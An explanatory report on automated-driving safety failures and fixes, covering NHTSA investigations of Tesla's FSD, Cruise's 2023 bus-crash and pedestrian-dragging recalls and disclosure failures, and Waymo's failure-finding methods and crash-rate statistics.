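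Patches have worked better against failures that drivers can't help noticing. NHTSA had received about 300 complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car slows for no visible reason, when it began investigating in 2022. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that, after software updates in early 2022, complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. The drop is probably too large to be explained only by owners tiring of complaining. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, judging that the updates seemed to have worked and that the demonstrated risk was low. Electrek reported that Tesla also released six updates in 2025 during an investigation of Summon, which moves a car through a car park without anyone driving it, and that NHTSA then closed that case.

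### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Cars using FSD had a related problem, because they also had to warn the driver when their cameras could not see well enough. Tesla introduced software to detect this when it began removing radar in mid-2021. NHTSA started investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more.

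NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the warnings failed because the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing a patch on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the patch might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the patch or which cars had it, and it doubted the detection system both before and after the change. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, so there may be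 more than the agency has counted. In a companion document, NHTSA noted Tesla's public claim in April 2025 that a new way of reading its cameras, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test sets contained, and how often the detector missed a real case or raised a false alarm. It also asked what Tesla had given up to get fewer false alarms and less unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Uber's braking pause in Tempe involved the same trade-off, and only counts of both errors would show how Tesla had balanced them.

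In 2024 Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime, only months after a recall intended to make Autopilot's alerts harder to miss. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring frequent alarms, and NHTSA asked it to explain the change. The letter also quotes public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk. When a driver asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA asked whether Tesla considered such statements accurate, and gave the company until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter.

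### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles because FSD sometimes ran red lights, although the requirement to stop at them was already known, or steered into lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some cases, the car stopped at a red light and then drove off before the light changed. The agency is examining whether such sudden mistakes leave even an attentive driver enough time to intervene, which is a stricter test than whether the driver was watching.

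Several incidents occurred at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted on the problem there, but did not specify how. A corrected map could fix only that intersection, while a better traffic-light detector might help at thousands. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentioned that Tesla had updated FSD that same week without commenting on the investigation. This does not establish that the update addressed the violations.

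By December 2025, complaints to NHTSA had risen from 44 to 62, perhaps partly because of the publicity. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for every relevant software change and any measured reduction in violations. Tesla can search its fleet for tunnel exits, but it could not readily list its own reported traffic violations. It requested more time, and one reason it gave was that keyword searches for violations had returned so many unrelated items that staff still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

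Tesla's defence to regulators and courts is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers in the reported accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. The investigation appears to remain open, with no published measurement of whether any patch has reduced the violations.

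### A car without a supervisor

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat robotaxis without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, although no crash had prompted it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the evidence Tesla used to certify that they meet federal safety standards, including any decision that some standards do not apply. Tesla could not resolve this question with a software patch.

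Tesla maintains that the cars comply. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the Cybercab would not be subject to the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for exempted designs. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, saw no reasonable interpretation under which it could comply.

A second inquiry concerns how Tesla's robotaxis drive. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the agency was reviewing a petition about speeding in active school zones. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* adds that it covers both Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs, and rests on one report to the agency, three on social media and some video links. This evidence is thin, and it is unclear whether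 Tesla has changed the software in response. A Cybercab has no brake pedal, so a passenger cannot brake for a school zone as an attentive driver could in a customer's car.

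## Cruise's two recalls of 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had been running robotaxis without drivers in San Francisco since 2021. With no driver to take over, any software error that needed an intervention could become a crash. In 2023 the company filed two recalls with NHTSA, each after a single crash. Cruise had never sold its cars, so it had no owners to notify, and each recall amounted to a software update and a public explanation of what had gone wrong.

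### A bus in two sections

On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus (two sections connected by a flexible joint) pulled out of a stop on Haight Street in front of a Cruise car. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late and hit the bus's rear bumper at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was injured.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes the tracking error. As the bus left the stop, the ADS detected both sections. The rear section then moved between the car and the front section and hid the front section completely. The ADS kept predicting that the front section would drive on and that the rear section would follow because the two are connected. When the bus braked, its rear section slowed visibly, but the ADS still relied on its prediction for the hidden front section.

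Driving software has good reason to track objects after they go out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had discarded too much of the pedestrian's history. Cruise's software had the opposite problem, because it kept a prediction about the bus that was already contradicted by measurements of the visible half. A general fix might require the software to discard predictions about a vehicle's hidden part when they conflict with measurements of the visible part. This would also cover truck trailers and towed caravans. Cruise reported only that the scenario would not recur after the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the patch was that broad.

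Cruise installed the patch on all 300 affected systems on 25 March, two days after the crash, while it was still investigating when the failure could occur and how well the patch worked. It completed the investigation on 29 March. In a blog post quoted in The Brake Report's *Cruise recalls robotaxis after crash*, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, presented the episode as an example of the company's ability to diagnose and fix problems quickly. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, so the crash may have resulted from a regression.

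Cruise called the circumstances rare and the crash anomalous. It knew of only one such collision in the ten weeks that the faulty software was in use. But articulated buses ordinarily leave a stop, straighten out and brake for traffic a few seconds later. A Cruise car was probably much less often so close behind that a late reaction mattered. Vogt conceded that the bus had behaved in a "reasonable and predictable" way, as The Star's *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023) reported. He also said that he did not expect Cruise's cars to run into the back of a city bus under any conditions. The company did not estimate how often the failure would recur per mile.

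### The pedestrian at Fifth and Market

The second crash happened on the evening of 2 October 2023. A woman crossing Fifth Street against the signal walked across a Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath.

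Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted. The main events below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, in which the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | Event |
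|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car, in the next lane, is doing 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands the car to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The ADS registers a side impact. |
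| +1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The ADS had detected the woman 38 seconds before impact and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS tracked and classified her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the space ahead.

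Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. In its summary, Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have stopped in time. Koopman puts more weight on the calculation because the industry often cites fast reactions as an advantage of automated driving.

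### How a side impact led to a pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, it used the other object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The resulting track did not match her position, so the software registered an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.

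The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact. It treated a side impact as less severe and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and began to look for another. A correct map might have kept the car where it was by chance, but it would not have made the software any better at locating a person.

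Pulling over makes sense after most collisions because a car that stays in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles, including ambulances, and another driver may hit it. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. San Francisco had repeatedly complained about Cruise cars blocking streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that such criticism may have influenced the design.

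The rule is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its path. Even moving slowly for a few feet can cause terrible injuries to a person underneath, so moving is justified only if p × H is smaller than C, where p is the probability that someone is there, H is the harm moving would do to them, and C is the harm from waiting. Waiting briefly on a 25 mph street does little harm, so p would have to be extremely small. The software could not reliably judge that it was, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian.

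A short wait would also have let a person check. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. According to Cruise's interview notes, one operator had seen the woman on the hood and heard bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not verify this. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

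The car could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped earlier because the woman's body was interfering with its wheels. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the difference as a malfunction. The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the system mistaking the collision for a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It ruled out the system's intermittent classification of the woman as a pedestrian. Cruise's collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so recognising her more consistently would not by itself have changed the response.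 A data engine that responded to the crash by collecting more labelled pictures of pedestrians could therefore have missed the problem. Cruise needed better information about where she was, or a rule that kept the car still when that information was poor.

### The patch and the estimated risk

Cruise recalled 950 systems in November over software that had been in use for two years. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) defines the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, which could happen after it hit a pedestrian lying low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software on its supervised test cars and planned to update the rest before they drove without supervision again.

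Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but it did not disclose the new rule. The software might now wait after any contact with a possible person, or it might only distinguish frontal from side impacts better. The first change would also protect someone who slid under the car from the side, while the second might not. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, Cruise's published result covers only the event that prompted the patch.

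Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an attachment to the filing, estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise reached this range after a three-week review of driving data and simulations. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate of one per R miles, the chance of at least one in m miles is:

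1 − e^(−m/R)

The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39 percent at the upper end of the estimated risk and 5 percent at the lower end. Cruise was therefore somewhat or very unlucky to have such a crash so early. At the same estimated risk, a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have between 5 and 50 of these collisions annually.

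The estimate did not yet exist on 3 October, when Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting people very close to or under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The later estimate suggests that another such crash within the next few weeks was unlikely. Still, Cruise kept driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the crash, although it had patched its whole fleet within two days of a minor collision with a bus.

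### Could Cruise have written the rules first?

In the bus crash, the basic requirement already existed: any driving system has to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. A hazard analysis could also have listed articulated buses and partly hidden vehicles, both common in a city. But an analysis of the whole car might not have exposed an error that depended on how the software linked the bus's two sections. To find it, engineers would have had to examine that link or simulate articulated buses pulling out, turning and braking in many combinations. Cruise could reasonably have done this before the January release, though the combinations that matter are easier to identify after one has caused a crash.

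Cruise's staff considered the October crash much harder to foresee. They called the idea that the car should have kept track of the pedestrian "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The crash followed a strange sequence in which another driver hit a pedestrian without braking, she landed in front of a Cruise car, and the software misjudged the impact. Developers can imagine endless sequences like this, and a precaution against each one may create other dangers, such as more cars stranded in traffic.

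But a hazard analysis can start from the car's action, moving after a collision, and identify when that would cause harm. It does not have to predict how the person came to be under the car. A person could also end up there after falling from a bicycle or tripping at the kerb, with no second vehicle involved. Koopman proposes that the car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, before it moves. He also argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

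He wrote this after the crash, but Cruise's design supports his argument. The software already treated unidentified objects as possible people and had a response that kept the car still. Its designers had evidently recognised that moving could be dangerous after some collisions, and they would have known that the sensors covered the area closest to the car poorly. But they did not ask what the car should do if it got the location of the impact wrong. Hazard analysis is well suited to that question, unlike a data engine that needs millions of miles of driving to collect an example.

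The recall did not address another requirement, that the car respond when a person is in danger in the next lane. Exponent says the failure to anticipate that the woman might re-enter the car's lane contributed to the first impact. Koopman also objects to the car accelerating while she was still crossing its lane, since California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. On 16 October, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It later closed the investigation with the recall, although two of the four incidents that prompted the investigation involved cars encroaching on people in crosswalks rather than a car's behavior after a collision.

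### What Cruise told the regulators

News of the dragging spread slowly even within Cruise. Remote assistance staff initially reported a minor collision. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but the managers dealing with the crash did not learn of it that night. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the company's first meetings with officials.

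At those meetings, Cruise intended to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". A company lawyer preparing for the NHTSA meeting had called the car's second movement the biggest issue, but nobody explained that movement to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Connection problems interrupted the video. NHTSA received the complete recording that afternoon, but the DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, and kept saying so after its communications staff knew it was false.

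Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency requires companies to describe what happened after a crash as well as before it. Cruise added the dragging to its third report after GM urged it to. Anyone relying on the first report would have learned that another car had thrown a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, and might have concluded that robotaxis needed to brake sooner, but would have had no reason to examine the rule for pulling over. Regulators could not ask other developers whether their cars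 might do the same, and those developers could not check their own software for a failure they had not heard of. The first public account of the dragging appears to have been a Forbes article on 6 October, based on information from a San Francisco politician.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that its failure to disclose the dragging was part of the reason. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi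 programme. Cruise had not returned to driverless service by then, so it never built up a record of how the new collision rule performed in driverless operation, the use for which it had written the rule.

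## How Waymo finds failures, releases fixes and measures the result

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, roughly fifty times Cruise's total. Waymo has the strongest claim to finding failures before they hurt anyone, because it searches its logs for all kinds of poor driving, not only collisions, and tests fixes in simulation before releasing them.

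### Driver, simulator and critic

Waymo describes its method in two company posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It trains three large models: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates traffic and sensor data, and a Critic that judges driving. All three are based on one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The large versions are too slow to run in a car or to cover hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them.

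The Critic reviews the millions of miles that Waymo's robotaxis drive each week and flags poor driving, including danger, traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. It can flag an event even if the car hit nothing and no passenger complained. Waymo also follows up on reports from riders and local communities.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a cyclist because it reacted two seconds late. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same scene, such as slowing down sooner, and adds it to the training data. It then runs the retrained Driver in closed-loop simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. Waymo calls this its outer loop. In an inner loop, the Driver trains entirely in simulation through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones.

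Waymo's robotaxis lack the supervising driver who reveals errors in Tesla's customer cars, so Waymo has to rely on the Critic instead of that driver's judgement. However, Waymo's logs also include situations that a supervising driver would have corrected without noticing.

Waymo can also simulate how a real event might have continued beyond what the fleet recorded. In one example Waymo published, a simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and laser-scanner images. Engineers can use this to test many responses to an encounter the fleet has had only once, provided the generated world behaves like the real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo bases its claim of realism on internal benchmarks. Waabi, a rival, claims a score of 99.7 percent for how closely its software's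 driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Its chief executive wants developers to prove such realism before anyone relies on simulated tests.

Waymo relies on the Critic so that the Driver doesn't evaluate its own driving. But the Critic, the Driver and the Simulator share a foundation model, so all three may have the same gaps. Tesla's driving network and simulator may also share gaps with each other.

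A separate validation layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that fails. This restores some of the written requirements that a purely end-to-end network lacks. The layer still works only if someone has written the right rule and the sensors have detected what the rule covers. Waymo's two posts give no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many faults the Critic misses.

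### Searching 6.4 million miles for rare scenes

Waymo's researchers have described one such search in much more detail. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of difficult scenes for testing end-to-end networks. The researchers started with logs from automated and manual driving, in which software had already labelled the road users, their movements and the map. They then used rules to find scenes in 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, special vehicles and debris. One rule selects scenes where an oncoming vehicle cuts across the car's path, and another selects scenes where a cyclist loses control nearby. For a category called "Spotlight", they used Gemini, Google's language model, to search for particular rare objects.

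In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of those miles, or 0.03 percent of the original mileage. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long.

One mile in about 3,000 is far more frequent than serious-injury crashes, which human drivers in Waymo's areas have about once every five million miles. Drivers must therefore normally get through most of the selected scenes unharmed. The scenes are useful for learning a requirement before an injury reveals it, but the dataset will contain few of the combinations of circumstances that cause the worst crashes.

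The human reviewers judged about 70 percent of the search's selections to be false alarms. Xu and colleagues report no similar check of the 6.38 million miles that the search rejected, so it's unclear how many dangerous scenes it missed. Including a condition in the search criteria also doesn't ensure that the cars can handle it. The criteria already included flooded roads and roadwork closures, both of which caused trouble for Waymo's robotaxis in 2026.

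After finding a scene, the team used three rated paths to define what the car should have done. Labellers first marked the earliest moment when the critical event was visible. A prediction model then proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and the labellers chose three and rated them from 0 to 10. Each path started with ten points and lost two for a safety, legal or reaction-time violation and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

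A network earns points for planning a path close to one of these. If it stays within a set tolerance, it gets that path's full rating, s. Otherwise its score is:

s × 0.1^(d/τ − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path and τ is the tolerance, which grows with speed. At 25 mph or more, the sideways tolerance three seconds ahead is one metre, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores about 6.3. The final score combines results for three and five seconds ahead and has a minimum of 4, which a network gets even if it turns right when every rated path goes left.

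This method allows for several good paths, unlike a comparison with the single path the recorded car took. But it can give the minimum score to a good path that the labellers didn't choose. Like shadow mode, it evaluates only the plan, because Xu and colleagues considered realistic sensor simulation too expensive for the benchmark.

They also tested how much the rare scenes helped a deliberately simple network. Training it on the dataset raised its score on similar scenes from 7.14 to 7.22, while adding more cameras and letting it consider several answers brought the score to 7.39. The gain from about 2,000 carefully chosen training scenes was small, but this is weak evidence about Waymo's own Driver, which is far more capable.

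### Other people's crashes

A developer can also learn from dangers its own fleet has not encountered. Waymo (2023) lists collision avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes among its evidence for safety. In a reconstruction, engineers recreate a crash between human drivers in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the driving software to see whether it would have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

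Collision avoidance tests put the software in an emergency, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and compare its response with that of a reference driver. Waymo's reference driver is a model of a human who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also validates its system on closed courses, where engineers can stage dangerous scenes without endangering the public.

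Reconstructing crashes that have already hurt someone lets a developer learn a requirement before its own cars injure anyone. The main limitation is that these crashes involve human mistakes, so reconstructing them would probably not have helped Cruise find the flaw in its collision rule.

Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving technology, describes another approach in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Its tool Meteor starts with a failure and proposes a cause. In the company's example, the proposed cause was that the network gave too little weight to small, low objects that blended into the road. Meteor then searches for other scenes that should produce the same failure if the explanation is correct. If they do, it collects them for training, and a second tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions with different shapes, positions, weather and light.

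Engineers otherwise choose the scope of a correction in a search query, but with Meteor that scope could be tested against the recordings. However, this is Mobileye's own account, and the company gives no measured results. Mobileye also excludes "black swan" events, its term for essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions, because it cannot realistically train against them.

### Approving a release and correcting one

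Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands to a new city or introduces a new type of vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the criteria cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well in the intended location, reduces known risks and has monitoring in place to catch new ones. The overall standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which means the remaining risk must stay within targets set in advance. Waymo also maintains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to operate without a human driver. A Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision, but both are internal, so approval depends on Waymo's own judgement of its evidence.

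Waymo handles faults discovered after release differently. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates its response to a fault that made some cars drive on past stopped school buses. Field monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September 2025, although police had issued no citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events traced the behaviour. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, a patch sent out before the next scheduled version, and started analysing how much risk the fault posed.

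Waymo validated the hotfix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. The first committee had dealt with the urgent question of changing the software. The Safety Board decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Because the recall came after the whole fleet had the patch, its date is a poor guide to how quickly Waymo acted. The 44 days between the first known case and the start of the rollout are a better measure.

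The staged release also left the fault in the remaining cars for longer. Police issued the last of twelve citations linked to the fault on 14 November, during the rollout. The new version included other improvements for school buses, so it is harder to tell from later driving how much the main correction helped. According to Waymo, the fault caused no collisions, so neither the fault nor its correction affected the company's crash rate.

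### Waymo's crash record

That crash rate is low. The latest figures on Waymo's public Safety Impact website cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts the relevant crashes it has reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its robotaxis drive most.

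Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. The benchmark includes an upward correction for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be roughly three quarters. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent less frequent, and this comparison uses no such correction.

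Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95 percent less frequent, but this result is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, gives a 95 percent interval of about 85 to 99 percent fewer crashes, assuming the benchmark is exact. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious and lists a crash's severity as unknown until it gets the report.

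The reduction differs greatly between types of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
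| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The robotaxi can do less to prevent many of these because it is often the vehicle in front.

The hub uses methods that Waymo's researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals, but its newest figures have not been peer-reviewed. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that comparison's main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it needs no mileage figures. Its findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with those of the 2025 comparison.

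### Independent checks and the choice of benchmark

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. Robotaxi companies report tiny scrapes, while people often do not. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses a different method to deal with this problem. The three researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis.

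They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate was 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, although that difference could be due to chance. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to say whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

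The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on very few miles. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes independently, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and on company descriptions, some heavily redacted. They found that 31 of the 64 robotaxis had nobody inside. Empty cars lower the number of injury crashes because there are fewer people to hurt. This benefits the public unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

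Newer equipment explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The second comparison addresses a common objection that Waymo measures new cars full of sensors against a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' view that measuring against such a fleet mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking.

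Drivers of new cars can still be drunk, tired or distracted. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider the average driver a legitimate benchmark, but stress that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, only about six fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles.

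### Whether the rate has fallen

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on the surface streets where they operate, but weaker evidence that the data engine works. The cars also have sensors on every side and never drive drunk or tired, and they would keep these advantages even if Waymo stopped updating the software. If the data engine works, the crash rate should fall over time.

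The published figures show at most a modest fall in Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, at 220 million in *From the road* (2026), and at 271 million. At the same three mileages, the reduction in serious crashes was 92, 94 and 95 percent, but there were too few of these crashes for the change to mean much.

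These are averages over all the miles since driverless service began, so they respond slowly to recent improvement. An earlier edition of the hub gives 0.74 injury crashes per million miles. That edition probably covers the 127 million miles to September 2025 described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). If so, Waymo had about 94 injury crashes in the first 127 million miles and 89 in the next 144 million. The rate for the later miles alone would be about 0.62, a drop of one sixth.

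Chance could easily produce a drop of that size with so few crashes. The human benchmark also fell between the two editions, from 3.97 to 3.77, which suggests that the robotaxis were driving in slightly easier places on average. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is also based on few crashes (16). Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as it develops and expands.

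Maintaining that level is still an achievement, because Waymo more than doubled its total mileage in nine months, added Atlanta to the comparison and kept changing its software. If new roads and regressions had been creating common dangers faster than patches removed them, the injury rate should have risen. It didn't, which supports the convergence interpretation for crashes frequent enough to measure.

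Rare failures hardly affect the average. A hypothetical fault that injures someone once every 50 million miles would add only 0.02 to a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Over Waymo's whole record, it would account for five or six of about 183 injury crashes, and someone would have to recognise that those five or six shared a cause. Koopman argues, according to Infobae, that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down such edge cases.

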